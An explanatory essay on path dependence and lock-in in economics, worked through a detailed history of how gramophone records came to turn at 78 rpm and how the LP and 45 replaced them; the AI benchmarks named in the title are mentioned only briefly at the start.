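# Whether arbitrary early choices become fixed standards: the 78 rpm record, AI benchmarks and AI safety standards

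## What path dependence and lock-in mean

Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. According to a popular story, gramophone records turned at 78 revolutions per minute because an early machine happened to run at that speed and the rest of the industry copied it. This story needs testing against the historical record. So does a similar worry that artificial intelligence (AI) benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems), reporting formats and safety standards are becoming fixed in the same way, before anyone has tested their merits.

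The record story combines several claims. One is that the first choice was arbitrary, meaning that somebody picked among workable options for reasons unrelated to how well each worked. Such choices are common and often harmless. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) mentions the Uccello clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral, whose hands turned anticlockwise. That convention disappeared after about 1550, and clockwise clocks presumably serve people no worse.

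The teller also claims that the choice stuck. Lock-in means that a choice persists because each user would lose by switching alone, even if all might gain by switching together. Arthur's illustration is an island where cars arrive at roughly the same time and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. At first they use both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else adopts it. After that, a driver who thinks the other side would be better can do nothing useful about it alone, and small inducements to individual drivers would probably fail too.

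The islanders' habit is a de facto standard, a practice that most of a field follows although no body has required it. A formal standard is a written specification that a recognised standards body has agreed and published. Auriol and Benaim (2000), in *Standardization in Decentralized Economies*, counted about 2,850 technical committees and 30,000 experts in the work of the International Organization for Standardization, and more than 700 organisations in the United States promoting their own, sometimes contradictory, specifications. A committee may also write down what most of an industry already does, so an arbitrary habit can become a formal standard without anyone having examined it.

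The economic historian Paul David, who developed the idea of path dependence alongside Arthur, took its exact meaning from probability theory. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the example of a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one white ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After many draws the share of red balls settles, but it may settle near 20 per cent in one run and near 70 per cent in the next, depending mostly on the first few draws. In versions where a leading colour gains more than its proportional share of new balls, one colour ends up with practically the whole urn, and nobody can say beforehand which.

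People often confuse path dependence with chaos, in which a tiny difference in the starting point determines everything that follows. Under path dependence, two urns that start out identical can end up with very different contents because of the draws made along the way. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* (Page) and *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) both separate the two ideas. For anyone investigating a standard, finding the first machine is therefore only part of the job, since the next dozen adopters may have mattered just as much.

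### Three conditions for lock-in

David's 1985 article named three conditions that together make lock-in likely. First, the parts of a system have to fit each other, as a record has to suit the speed of the turntable and a typist's training has to suit the layout of the keys. David called this technical interrelatedness. Second, there are increasing returns to adoption, so an option becomes more valuable to the next user as more people use it. Third, people have made investments in equipment or skill that are hard to reverse. These investments create a switching cost, which is whatever users must spend or give up to move to another standard.

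Durable equipment alone would not keep a standard in place for long, because equipment wears out. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, explains in a survey of the subject why a standard can outlast every machine that first used it. Railway track and wagons wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service. An owner who replaced everything at once would pay heavily, and the line would no longer connect with neighbouring ones.

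A converter, which is a device or method that lets users of different standards work together, weakens lock-in. A turntable with several speeds is one example. Converters can be hard to foresee. David gives the example of Thomas Edison, who built direct-current electricity systems and did not anticipate that anyone would devise an economical converter to link them to distant users through alternating-current networks.

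The outcome also depends on how much incompatibility hurts users. Auriol and Benaim modelled short-sighted users who arrive in random order and choose between two standards, and varied how each user's benefit grows with a standard's market share. If the benefit grows at an increasing rate, so that users lose a lot whenever agreement is incomplete, a single standard always emerges, and it is sometimes the inferior one. Their examples are traffic rules and electrical norms. If the benefit grows at a constant rate, as they suppose it does for telephones, users settle on the better standard. If it levels off, several standards can survive. They place music players in this last group, because listeners need a good supply of discs but care little how many more people own the same machine. On this model, record speed is unlikely to stay locked in, whatever its origin.

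### Arthur's two tables

Arthur turned increasing returns into a model simple enough to work through by hand. According to IIASA, the research institute that issued his 1983 working paper, getting the work into a journal took six years and 14 rewrites. Arthur stated the basic model in algebra, and the first table below follows Puffert's adaptation, which adds numbers. The numbers in the second table are Arthur's own, from the 1989 journal version.

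Anyone can adopt either of two technologies, A and B, and nobody owns or promotes them. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose on arrival because their old machine has worn out. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B. They consider only the current benefit of each technology, which depends on how many people have already adopted it.

| Previous adoptions of the technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
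|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A: payoff from A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| People who prefer A: payoff from B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| People who prefer B: payoff from A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| People who prefer B: payoff from B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Suppose technologies A and B compete, and every ten adoptions of either one raise its payoff by 1. Someone who prefers B starts with a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A, so they will take A only if it is more than 20 adoptions ahead. If 80 people have adopted A and 59 have adopted B, this person gets 16 from A and 15.9 from B, and takes A. Everyone who comes later also takes A, whichever technology they prefer, so its lead keeps growing.

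Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. Arthur showed that it must eventually reach the switching point on one side or the other, and with these numbers the two sides are equally likely. The lead must exceed the strength of the initial preference divided by the gain from each further adoption, here 2 divided by 0.1, or 20. This can be slow. By the standard formula for a fair coin-tossing game, a lead of 21 takes 441 adoptions on average. If each adoption added 0.5 to the payoff instead of 0.1, a lead of 5 would be enough and the average would fall to 25 adoptions.

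Without increasing returns, early luck has no lasting effect. If payoffs stay constant, each type of adopter keeps choosing its favourite and the market drifts towards an even split. If payoffs fall with use, whichever technology is ahead becomes less attractive and its lead keeps shrinking.

The model also explains why lock-in is hard to undo. If A goes on to 200 adoptions while B stays at 59, a newcomer who prefers B gets 28 from A and 15.9 from B. Earlier, a subsidy of 1 or 2 would have tipped the choice, but now it takes more than 12 to get one newcomer to choose B. The table doesn't show that A is the worse technology, since only half the population would have liked B slightly better and the other half would have been unhappy if B had won.

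Arthur illustrated the possibility of a bad outcome with a second table, in which everyone has the same payoffs and B improves faster than A.

| Previous adoptions of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first newcomer picks A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. That choice raises A's payoff a little and leaves B's at 4, so the second newcomer has slightly more reason to pick A, and nobody ever adopts B. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 if the same people had chosen it.

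Arthur acknowledged that the order of arrival makes no difference in the second table. Strictly speaking, that table shows lock-in without path dependence, because the newcomers end up with A every time. In the first table, chance determines the winner, but the winner is no worse than the loser. The familiar story combines accident and inferiority: everyone is stuck with a worse standard that won by chance. But evidence that a standard won by chance doesn't show that it is worse.

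### Could people have avoided the mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this work, split path dependence into three degrees in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They illustrate the degrees with the contest between the VHS and Betamax videocassette formats. Path dependence is first-degree if the formats were equally good and VHS won by chance, since the early choice then had lasting effects but did no harm. It is second-degree if Betamax later turned out to be better, but nobody could have known that when the choice was made. It is third-degree if the mistake is avoidable, meaning that people knew enough to see that Betamax was better and had a feasible way of getting it, or could switch today at a cost below the benefit, and still stayed with VHS.

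They consider only the third degree a market failure, and they doubt it happens often. They return to Arthur's second table and ask what the newcomers know. In one reading, everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, as it would with a shared standard. B is then better for any group larger than thirty. If people know the table and expect a large group, they can all choose B from the start.

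This is a fair point, but everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both stable outcomes. A person who expects the others to choose A would be foolish to choose B alone, and people who know the table still don't know what the others will do. David had already observed in 1985 that a system might win merely because buyers expected it to.

In the other reading, which is Arthur's own, the number of earlier adopters permanently fixes each person's payoff. Anyone who knows the table would then rather wait than go first, and Liebowitz and Margolis say that somebody has to pay the early adopters. The obvious candidate is an owner or sponsor of one of the technologies, who can lose money on early adopters and recover it from later ones. The arithmetic favours B, whose owner could top up every newcomer's payoff to 10 by paying 6 to the first, a little less to each one after that, and nothing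 from the twenty-first onwards, about 63 in all. By the ninetieth adoption, B is worth 31 to a newcomer while A, which nobody has adopted, is still worth 10, so the owner has plenty of room to charge for B.

Sponsorship can therefore prevent the error in the second table if there is a sponsor who knows how the payoffs will develop. Patents and copyrights make such a sponsor plausible for many products. One is less plausible for a practice that nobody owns, which is why Puffert considers the spread of railway gauges a good fit for Arthur's assumptions.

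The videocassette contest is hard to assign to either camp, because a product can win on merit and gain from imitation at the same time. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with one hour of recording time. The makers of VHS chose a larger cassette, and the VHS machines that the American company RCA began selling in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that buyers got the format they wanted, and they make a good case that Betamax was not the better product for home use. Puffert accepts this, but he also cites research by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it.

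### When foresight is missing

David replied that the third of the three degrees is almost empty by definition. If everyone knows that a change would leave them better off, even after the costs of negotiating and carrying it out, it is hard to see why they would not make it. Such cases will be "as scarce as hens' teeth", and their scarcity is little evidence about whether early choices matter. David and Arthur use lock-in more broadly, to mean any stable state, good, bad or indifferent, that a system will not leave without an outside shock. David adds that the cost of escape deserves attention even when escaping is not worthwhile, because a different early choice might have spared people the problem.

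David's other reply is that "historical accident" wrongly suggests the early choices were careless or random. The engineers and firms in the well-known cases acted deliberately and with profit in mind, but they did not foresee the larger system that others would build around their work. The two camps in the videocassette contest, for instance, did not anticipate how important rented films would become. An early choice can therefore be sensible for its first purpose but arbitrary for the purpose it ends up serving.

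Puffert's own answer centres on imperfect foresight. When a technology is new and its market untested, nobody has the payoff table. Adopters and suppliers may both wrongly believe that A will keep yielding a higher payoff than B, which leaves no knowledgeable sponsor to step in. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify such a case as second-degree path dependence and say that no one erred, given what was known. Puffert does not really dispute the label, but he rejects the inference that the case is therefore unimportant.

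British railways went on using small coal wagons until after the Second World War. Puffert reports calculations by the historian Scott that larger modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the small wagons had many different owners, the rules required railways to carry them or compensate those owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old stock had gone. The change came only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. The small wagons were wasteful whether or not keeping them was an avoidable error, which depends on what it would have cost to reform the rules earlier. Scott did not work that out.

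The dispute leaves a practical problem of timing. A modest push can most easily change which option gets ahead near the start, but that is also when people know least about the options. Puffert notes that David had argued as early as 1987 that lock-in might come too quickly, before anyone knows how good the results of each path would be. David therefore advised governments not to pick winners, but to keep options open for longer than impatient market participants would like and to spend on finding out more before a commitment becomes hard to reverse. He granted that people go without a common standard in the meantime. How long to wait depends on how fast useful information is coming in.

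### Five questions to ask of a standard

Most claims that a standard is an accident of history do not distinguish between how the standard began, how it spread and how good it is. Five questions help to separate these issues.

1. Did people make the choice for reasons other than merit? They will nearly always have had some reason. What counts is whether it had to do with how well the option serves the purpose in question.

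2. Were there live alternatives? An option counts only if people at the time could have built or adopted it. If there was one workable way of doing the job, the order of events had nothing to decide.

3. What made later adopters follow? Increasing returns are one explanation. Others are that the option was simply better, that an owner promoted it, or that a law required it, and each of these would leave different traces in the record.

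4. Is the result worse than an available alternative? The comparison has to be with something people could actually have, and a case for switching now has to count the switching cost. An arbitrary standard can pass this test easily, as clockwise clocks do.

5. Did it persist after people knew its faults? A standard that users drop soon after a better one appears may have had an arbitrary origin, but it was never locked in to any serious degree. Where users can see the faults and stay anyway, the next thing to find out is what leaving would cost them, and whether anyone is in a position to organise a joint move.

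## How records came to turn at 78 revolutions per minute

The audio writer Oliver Read found nothing in the literature about why the industry chose 78 revolutions per minute (rpm). In a 1952 handbook on sound recording, he supposed that one of the early machines just happened to turn at that speed. This story may have appeared in print earlier.

In a later version of the story, a reader of *New Scientist*, Roger Worsley, traced the speed to clockwork motors built by Eldridge Johnson, a young mechanic who hoped to sell them for sewing machines. History of Rock's *Why 78, 45 and 33 1/3 record formats?* reproduces his letter to the magazine. The motors failed in that trade but suited the gramophone, and Worsley wrote that they turned at 78 rpm. If he is right, the industry copied a single machine. Johnson went on to found the Victor Talking Machine Company, which dominated the American record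 market for decades.

Why records turned at roughly 78 rpm, and not at 70 or 90, is a separate question from why the exact speed was 78.26 rpm in the United States and 77.92 rpm in much of Europe. Several popular accounts answer the second question and present it as an answer to the first.

### Thirty years of different speeds

Emile Berliner, who invented the gramophone, sold his first machines with a hand crank, so the speed depended on whoever was turning it. Copeland's *Manual of Analogue Sound Restoration Techniques* (British Library, 2008) lists the speeds that manufacturers recommended. Berliner's were about 100 rpm for the five-inch discs of 1890 to 1894 and about 70 for the seven-inch discs that followed. Brooks, in *Columbia History*, gives similar speeds for surviving discs: 70 to 72 rpm for most Berliner recordings, 75 to 76 for Victor's discs of 1900 to 1902, and 74 to 76 for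 the first Columbia discs.

Some discs fell well outside this range. According to the University of Surrey's *What is a 78rpm record* (2025), a session in Glasgow in 1899 was recorded at about 58.5 rpm, and the French company Pathé made 20-inch discs for large halls and the open air that turned at about 120 rpm.

Speed mattered because it set the balance between sound quality and playing time. On a disc turning at 78 rpm, about 16 inches of groove pass the needle each second when it is 2 inches from the centre. One vibration of a 3,000-hertz tone takes about five thousandths of an inch. At 70 rpm the same vibration has a tenth less room and is harder for a blunt needle to follow. But slower discs play for longer. A side that runs for three and a half minutes at 78 rpm would run for nearly four at 70 and about three at 90.

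Copeland, who worked at the British Library's sound archive, argued in his own letter to *New Scientist* that Berliner's choice of needle determined the approximate range of speeds. Edison's machines needed a jewelled stylus, but Berliner wanted something cheaper and used points that could be made from steel sewing needles and pins. The size of the point determined the size of the groove, and a groove of that size gave acceptable sound between about 70 and 90 rpm. George Brock-Nannestad, a Danish historian of recording, described the trade-off a little differently in a third letter, which he reprinted for a mailing list of sound archivists in *33 + 45 = 78* (Brock-Nannestad, 2006). He weighed playing time against the need for a clean cut in the wax of the original recording. Both men described a range of workable speeds, about 20 rpm wide, in which no particular speed stood out.

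Johnson's clockwork motor is a poor explanation for why records came to turn at one particular speed. Clockwork gramophones had a centrifugal governor, whose spinning weights held the turntable at whatever speed the owner had set with a screw. Copeland says owners could adjust the speed by about 20 per cent either way, so a governor centred on 78 would have allowed speeds from about 62 to 94 rpm. Worsley gives no source for his figure, and the early discs from Johnson's company play correctly at 75 or 76 rpm.

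The governor also let one machine play records made for different speeds. Anyone who owned a Victor machine could play a Columbia disc on it and, if the singer sounded shrill, turn the governor's screw to slow the disc. The companies therefore had little to lose by using different speeds, and they continued to do so for a quarter of a century.

Musical listeners minded wrong speeds more than the companies did. William Moran, a collector who co-founded the standard discography of Victor recordings, estimated that an error of 4 rpm shifts the music by about a semitone. His essay forms the main part of the Discography of American Historical Recordings' *Disc Playback Speed*. The soprano Marcella Sembrich was astonished to hear her first Victor recordings, made in 1904, play in the wrong key, and a colleague had to promise her that a slower turntable would correct the pitch. The Gramophone Company,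 Victor's British associate, printed the musical key on the labels of Clara Butt's records so that owners could adjust the turntable's speed to match their piano.

A simple alternative to a standard speed was to print the right speed on each label. Odeon did this on some of its European discs, with marks such as "74R" for 74 revolutions per minute. In 1908 a reader of the trade paper *Talking Machine World* asked why other companies could not do the same. Brooks notes that Victor and Columbia ignored the suggestion.

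### Where the number 78 came from

The earliest sign that 78 was chosen deliberately comes from Victor. For some years the company recorded its master discs at 76 rpm and intended customers to play them at 78, which made the music slightly faster and a little under half a semitone sharper. Brock-Nannestad told a conference in 1986 that Victor had mentioned this plan in a letter of 13 July 1910 to the Gramophone Company, when the two firms were trying to agree on a common practice. Copeland, who reports the conference paper, says the aim was a "more brilliant" sound. The Gramophone Company apparently thought the brilliance artificial and preferred to record and play at the same speed.

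Two years later the Gramophone Company also chose 78. Copeland's manual dates the decision to about 1912 and says that 78 was the average speed of the company's catalogue at the time. The company also held listening tests on its older recordings and published the results as a list of recommended speeds. Copeland's earlier letter to *New Scientist* says instead that 78 was the average, or possibly the median, of the results of those tests.

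The version in the manual is easier to believe because Copeland also found that many of the published speeds are wrong in a consistent way. Gramophones of 1912 had a speed regulator with 78 in the middle and unlabelled marks on either side, and he thinks the judges took each mark to mean 1 rpm when it meant about 2.5. A record they listed at 76 should then have been listed at 73. If he is right, the judges' machines already had 78 at the centre of the dial, so the number can hardly have come from their tests.

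The tests were also poor measurements. Moran found that the Gramophone Company, in its February 1912 catalogue, told customers to play certain records by the tenor Enrico Caruso at 81 rpm, although they match the pitch of the printed score at 75. Copeland's theory about the marks doesn't explain an error in that direction. The catalogue average may also have been wrong, since the University of Surrey puts the company's discs of about 1910 at around 76 rpm, with a lot of variation.

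The company may therefore have chosen 78 because it was the average, or used the average to justify a number that its American associate, Victor, already favoured. Copeland does not quote the 1910 letter, so it is unclear whether the letter mentions 78. If it does, Victor had the number first, and 78 began as a recording speed of 76 with a small addition. Brock-Nannestad concluded in 1994 that the standard "arrived by default".

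### A speed that Victor advertised but did not use

In its May 1912 catalogue, Victor told customers that it recorded every disc at 78 rpm and that they should set the regulator to that speed and "never change it". The company repeated this advice for years and added jokes to it. By 1915 it allowed owners to change the speed for dancers, or to reset it after the maid had dusted the machine.

Victor's May 1917 catalogue gave the correct speed as 76 rpm throughout and twice spelled the number out in words, so, as Moran points out, this cannot have been a simple printing error. Victor published a correction in July and returned to 78 in the November edition, although 76 was much closer to the true speed.

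Moran determined the speeds of hundreds of Victor's classical vocal recordings by matching them to a reed organ, and he found no lasting pattern. Records made on the same day in New York and at Camden, New Jersey, often run at different speeds, and different machines at Camden apparently ran at different speeds too. On four days in May 1908, Victor recorded at 72.73 rpm. At the speed the catalogue later advised, those singers would have sounded more than a semitone too high. Victor soon withdrew five sides from the last two of those days, and Moran suspects it did so because of their speed.

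The documented explanation for why a company would give its customers the wrong speed is the wish for brilliance. In his 1994 letter, Brock-Nannestad gave a different reason, that the faster playing speed made the records more durable. Brooks mentions a third possibility, that the heavy tone arms of the time dragged on the disc, so the turntable may have needed setting a couple of revolutions per minute fast to run correctly once the needle was down. Drag would have affected Columbia's machines too, which would also explain why Columbia advertised a speed at least 2 rpm above the one at which it usually recorded.

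### Columbia's 80, and the supposed compromise

Columbia's official speed was 80 rpm before it changed to 78. Copeland dates the change using company memoranda, which give 80 as the speed for all recordings made before 1 September 1927 on both sides of the Atlantic. Columbia's actual speeds varied as much as Victor's. Beardsley (1999), in *Speeds and pitching of 78rpm gramophone records*, found that the correct playing speeds of Clara Butt's Columbia records range from 76 to 83 rpm, although they date from years when the labels specified 80.

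Recording speeds varied partly because of how engineers set them. Brock-Nannestad described the Gramophone Company's method in an exchange that continues in Biel (2008), *New online publication*. The engineer tucked a slip of white paper under the wax and counted turns for a minute, aiming for 78. Michael Biel, a retired academic who reviewed books on recording history, replied that he preferred Columbia's instruction to count 20 turns in 15 seconds. That is quicker, and it works because 80 rpm gives a whole number of turns in 15 seconds, while at 78 rpm the engineer would have to judge nineteen and a half. The shorter count is less exact, though, because an error of a quarter of a turn puts the speed out by 1 rpm.

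Eighty rpm was a serious rival to 78. Edison used it for his discs and, unusually, his recordings did run at the advertised speed. The British Vocalion company and British Brunswick also used it. Copeland gives about 80 as the usual recommended speed for discs of this type until the late 1920s, and 78 after that.

Columbia adopted Victor's advertised speed of 78 rpm rather than meeting Victor halfway. Victor was already telling its customers to use 78 in 1912, and Columbia kept to 80 for another fifteen years before switching. Some people nevertheless explain the standard as a compromise. In the version that *analogue audio cylinders and 78 rpm* (2011) quotes, Victor used 76.59 rpm from 1900 and Columbia used 80, and the standard settled near the average because each company's records would play on the other's machines. The average is about 78.3, which is close to the standard, but the explanation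 doesn't fit how Columbia changed its speed. Its starting date is also wrong, since Johnson set up Victor only in 1901.

The figure of 76.59 rpm is also suspicious. Nobody setting a clockwork governor by counting turns could have aimed for a hundredth of a revolution. But the figure is almost exactly what a collector would read off a later measuring disc with 94 bars, and discs of this kind also produced the decimals in 78.26.

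Columbia's reasons for giving up 80 are harder to establish. The change came two years after both companies had adopted electrical recording, using microphones and amplifiers from the American firm Western Electric. Beardsley's measurements suggest that the new system did not come with a fixed speed. Engineers carefully controlled almost everything else about the process, but many early electrical Victors ran well below 78, and a duet by Tito Schipa and Lucrezia Bori plays correctly at around 74.

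A more likely explanation is that Victor and the Gramophone Company, the leading firms in America and Europe, had both been telling customers since 1912 to play records at 78 rpm. Owners left the speed regulator at 78 and would have had to keep adjusting it if another company specified a different speed. This would be a mild case of increasing returns, which is consistent with how slowly the standard took hold. Brooks says speeds settled "more or less" after 1925, the University of Surrey dates the nominal standard to about 1928, and Copeland thought the process was incomplete until the early 1930s.

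### Why 78.26 and 77.92

The decimals came instead from the stroboscope disc, a card or turntable rim with evenly spaced black bars. An electric lamp on an alternating-current supply brightens twice in every cycle, so it flashes 7,200 times a minute on a 60-hertz supply and 6,000 times on the 50-hertz supply that became usual in Europe. If the disc moves by exactly one bar between flashes, each bar takes the place of the one before and the pattern appears to stand still. This happens when the speed in rpm equals the number of flashes per minute divided by the number of bars.

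| Bars, 60-hertz light | Speed (rpm) | Bars, 50-hertz light | Speed (rpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80.00 | 75 | 80.00 |
| 91 | 79.12 | 76 | 78.95 |
| 92 | 78.26 | 77 | 77.92 |
| 93 | 77.42 | 78 | 76.92 |
| 94 | 76.60 | 79 | 75.95 |

A speed of exactly 78 rpm would need 92.3 bars in America and 76.9 in Europe. A disc can only have a whole number of bars, so the closest options are 92 and 77. Moran's odd-looking figures also come from whole numbers of bars, because he used a stroboscope with many rings of them. His 72.73 rpm, for example, is 7,200 divided by 99.

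The rival explanation is that 78 rpm came from the gearing of electric motors. A synchronous motor turns in step with the mains, and the simplest kind makes one revolution per cycle, or 3,600 a minute at 60 hertz. A 46:1 gear reduces that to 78.26 rpm. Hypertextbook's *Angular Speed of a Phonograph Record* quotes this account from a 1955 edition of Roland Gelatt's history of the phonograph. Gelatt wrote that speeds varied between 74 and 82 rpm until 1925, then stabilized with the arrival of electric turntables. The National Film and Sound Archive of Australia's *audio disc playing speed* gives this history in almost the same words but doesn't mention the gear.

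Warren Rex Isom later repeated the gear account in an anniversary issue of the journal of the Audio Engineering Society. Since a 45:1 gear would have given exactly 80 rpm, he had to explain why the engineers didn't use one. He wrote that Maxfield and Harrison, who developed the electrical recording system, wanted Victor to adopt it and so picked the ratio closer to Victor's speed.

The fullest reply to Isom comes from Biel, in *New online publication*, the message that began his exchange with Brock-Nannestad. He pointed out that the same engineers were also seeking the business of Columbia, whose official speed was 80. Western Electric supplied only the recording head, which the record companies fitted to their own turntables, and most of these ran on falling weights. Biel had once gone through more than a dozen books on the turntables of the period and found that all the turntables had governors,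 including those with electric motors. The motor drove the turntable faster than necessary and the governor held it back, so the gear ratio did not determine the final speed. Most electric turntables also used a rubbing wheel instead of gears, and its ratio need not be a whole number. The one model he thought might match Isom's description dates from the mid-1930s, when 78.26 was already established.

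Other evidence supports him on the machinery. Copeland says that most commercial recording lathes ran on weights until about 1940. *A Review of the Quest for Constant Speed*, a 1930s article in a film engineers' journal, reports that nothing had yet replaced the governor, although some types of equipment with synchronous motors no longer needed one. The electricity supply in homes was often unsuitable for synchronous motors. A 1928 advertisement in *The Talking Machine World* offers a phonograph motor that works on either direct or alternating current. Such a motor does not depend on the mains frequency for its speed, so gearing alone could not have held it at 78.26 rpm.

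Another motor theory has the same weakness. Simonton derives 78.26 rpm from the lathes used before electrical recording, which he supposes had ordinary induction motors running at about 1,720 rpm. A 22:1 gear would reduce that to 78.2 rpm. But an induction motor's speed varies with its load, so it could not have set the record speed to two decimal places. An editor's note below his message adds that some of Victor's recording turntables reportedly ran on falling weights into the 1930s, because electric motors hummed.

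The American figure alone cannot settle the argument, because 3,600 divided by 46 equals 7,200 divided by 92. The European figure, 77.92, is more helpful. At 50 hertz the same kind of motor makes 3,000 revolutions a minute, so reaching 77.92 takes a ratio of 38.5 to 1. A simple worm gear, which moves the wheel on by one tooth for each turn of the motor, can divide only by whole numbers, so the closest it could get is 78.95 or 76.92. Engineers could reach 77.92 with a more elaborate gear, and Brock-Nannestad reports that a synchronous machine in Oslo ran at that speed. But they would have gone to that trouble only if they were already aiming at 78, or at the reading on a 77-bar disc.

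Biel's account has a gap in its dates. He believed that stroboscope discs came into use in the mid-1920s and fixed the decimals then. Brock-Nannestad asked him for a precise reference to anyone using one on a turntable in that decade. Biel could offer only a disc printed by the Victor Talking Machine Company and mentions from the early 1930s. Given the company's name, the disc probably dates from before the radio company RCA bought Victor in 1929, but perhaps not long before. In *New online publication*, Brock-Nannestad answered that this left his question open. He doubted that the stroboscope came before recording machines with synchronous motors locked to 78.26. He had already objected that alternating current was far from universal. Within Britain, there was direct current as well as supplies at 25, 40, 50, 60, 83 and 85 hertz well into the 1930s.

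The stroboscope is still the better explanation. It gives both speeds by the same simple rule, and people could use it to check a turntable of any design, including the weight-driven lathes on which companies were making most of their records. But it lacks a dated example from the right years. Copeland also favours it, and adds that the two speeds eventually went into national standards, though never into an international one. Standards bodies on each side of the Atlantic thus adopted a speed that depended on the local electricity supply. The two speeds differ by less than half of one per cent, or about eight seconds in half an hour. Brock-Nannestad thought this mattered only in cases such as radio, where programmes have to end on time.

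Neither the stroboscope nor the gear explains why anyone was aiming at 78. Biel himself pointed out that somebody had chosen 78, at least for public consumption, before the stroboscope arrived. If the stroboscope or the gear had determined the speed, the natural choice would have been 80, which needs exactly 90 stroboscope bars in America and 75 in Europe, and a 45:1 gear at 60 hertz.

### How arbitrary the choice was

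Early machines influenced the speed of later records through their needles. Once Berliner had settled on cheap steel needles and the wide grooves that went with them, records would have sounded poor at 40 rpm and been too short at 150. Engineering explains the range from 70 to 90 rpm, but the evidence does not support the claim that the industry copied 78 from an early machine. There is no sign of a machine whose natural speed was 78 rpm, and the industry took about thirty years to agree on that number.

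Within the range, 78 had no known technical advantage. Engineers could count 80 more easily, and later they could check it exactly by lamplight on both continents. At 80, a side of three and a half minutes would have been about five seconds shorter. Either speed would have served buyers equally well if the companies had recorded at the one they advertised.

Averaging was still a sensible way for the Gramophone Company to decide. Its catalogue contained records made at different speeds, and its customers preferred not to adjust the regulator for each one, so a speed in the middle would do the least damage. The first question in the test for lock-in set out earlier is whether people chose for reasons other than merit. The company did, because it chose 78 to suit the records already in its warehouse and not for any advantage over nearby speeds. If its engineers had set their governors a little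 faster in the years before 1912, the same reasoning would have given 80. This is a modest form of path dependence, and it does not require the speed to have originated with a single machine.

Once 78 was the official speed, companies printed it on records made at other speeds. Columbia's printers put "Speed 78" on reissues of recordings from the years when the company used 80. In 1951 His Master's Voice, the Gramophone Company's main label, printed the same words in gold on a series of historic reissues, including discs that its own catalogues had once listed as "above 78" or "below 78". Collectors complained. IASA's *Speed*, a guideline from the International Association of Sound and Audiovisual Archives, still warns archivists not to trust the number, especially on discs from before the mid-1920s. They have to work out each disc's speed, often partly by ear, and write down what they decided.

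## How the 78 rpm record was replaced

American record companies took about thirty years to settle on 78 rpm and gave it up after about twenty more. In June 1948 Columbia introduced the long-playing record, or LP, which turned at 33⅓ rpm. RCA, by then the owner of Victor, responded in January 1949 with a small disc that turned at 45 rpm. Both companies slowed the record down, which lengthens the playing time but leaves less groove for each second of sound.

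### What a slower record gave up

The speed of the groove past the needle is the length of one turn multiplied by the number of turns per second. *A Record Changer and Record of Complementary Design* (Carson, Burt and Reiskind, 1949), the RCA engineers' paper on the 45, gives the dimensions of an ordinary 12-inch 78. The music began where the groove was 11½ inches across and ended where it was 3¾ inches across. The outermost turn is therefore about 36 inches long. At 78.26 rpm the disc makes 1.3 turns a second, so about 47 inches of groove pass the needle each second. The table compares this with the same disc turning at 33⅓ rpm.

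| Position on the side | At 78.26 rpm | At 33⅓ rpm |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost groove, 11½ inches across | 47 inches per second | 20 inches per second |
| Innermost groove, 3¾ inches across | 15 inches per second | 6.5 inches per second |

At the end of a 33⅓ rpm side, one vibration of a 3,000-hertz tone would occupy only about two thousandths of an inch of groove. The rounded tip of an ordinary needle, with a radius of three thousandths of an inch, was too blunt to follow such a wave accurately. In the formula that Carson and colleagues used, distortion rises roughly with the square of the tip's radius and falls with the fourth power of the groove's speed. By that formula, slowing the disc from 78.26 to 33⅓ rpm multiplies the distortion by about 30. A tip with a third of the radius reduces it by a factor of nine, and engineers could reduce it further by recording at a lower level or keeping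 the music away from the centre of the disc.

The finer needle could also follow a finer groove, which increased playing time even more than the slower speed did. Time's *LP Day* reported that Columbia had gone from about 100 grooves per inch to about 300. At 100 grooves per inch, the 12-inch disc in the table has room for nearly 390 turns, or five minutes at 78.26 rpm. Slowing it to 33⅓ rpm gives just under twelve minutes, and tripling the number of grooves as well gives 35. The first LPs played for only up to 22½ minutes. Biel says Columbia at first tried to keep the music out of the slow inner grooves, but the unused area looked wasteful.

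### Why 78 lasted as long as it did

The wide groove was a legacy of the acoustic gramophone. In *The Columbia Long-Playing Microgroove Recording System*, Goldmark, Snepvangers and Bachman (1949) point out that those machines had no amplifier, so the groove had to be sturdy enough to supply all the energy of the sound. Electric pickups and amplifiers removed that requirement, but the companies kept the old groove for about two more decades.

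Record buyers already owned machines and records made to the 78 rpm standard. In January 1949 *The New York Times* put the number of Americans with record players at 16 million, in a report reprinted in microgroove.jp's *Things I learned on Phono EQ curves, Pt.13*. A 1949 RCA advertisement in *Radio & Television Journal* cited 10 million phonographs and a billion records. Anyone who bought a record with a different speed and a finer groove would have needed another machine to play it.

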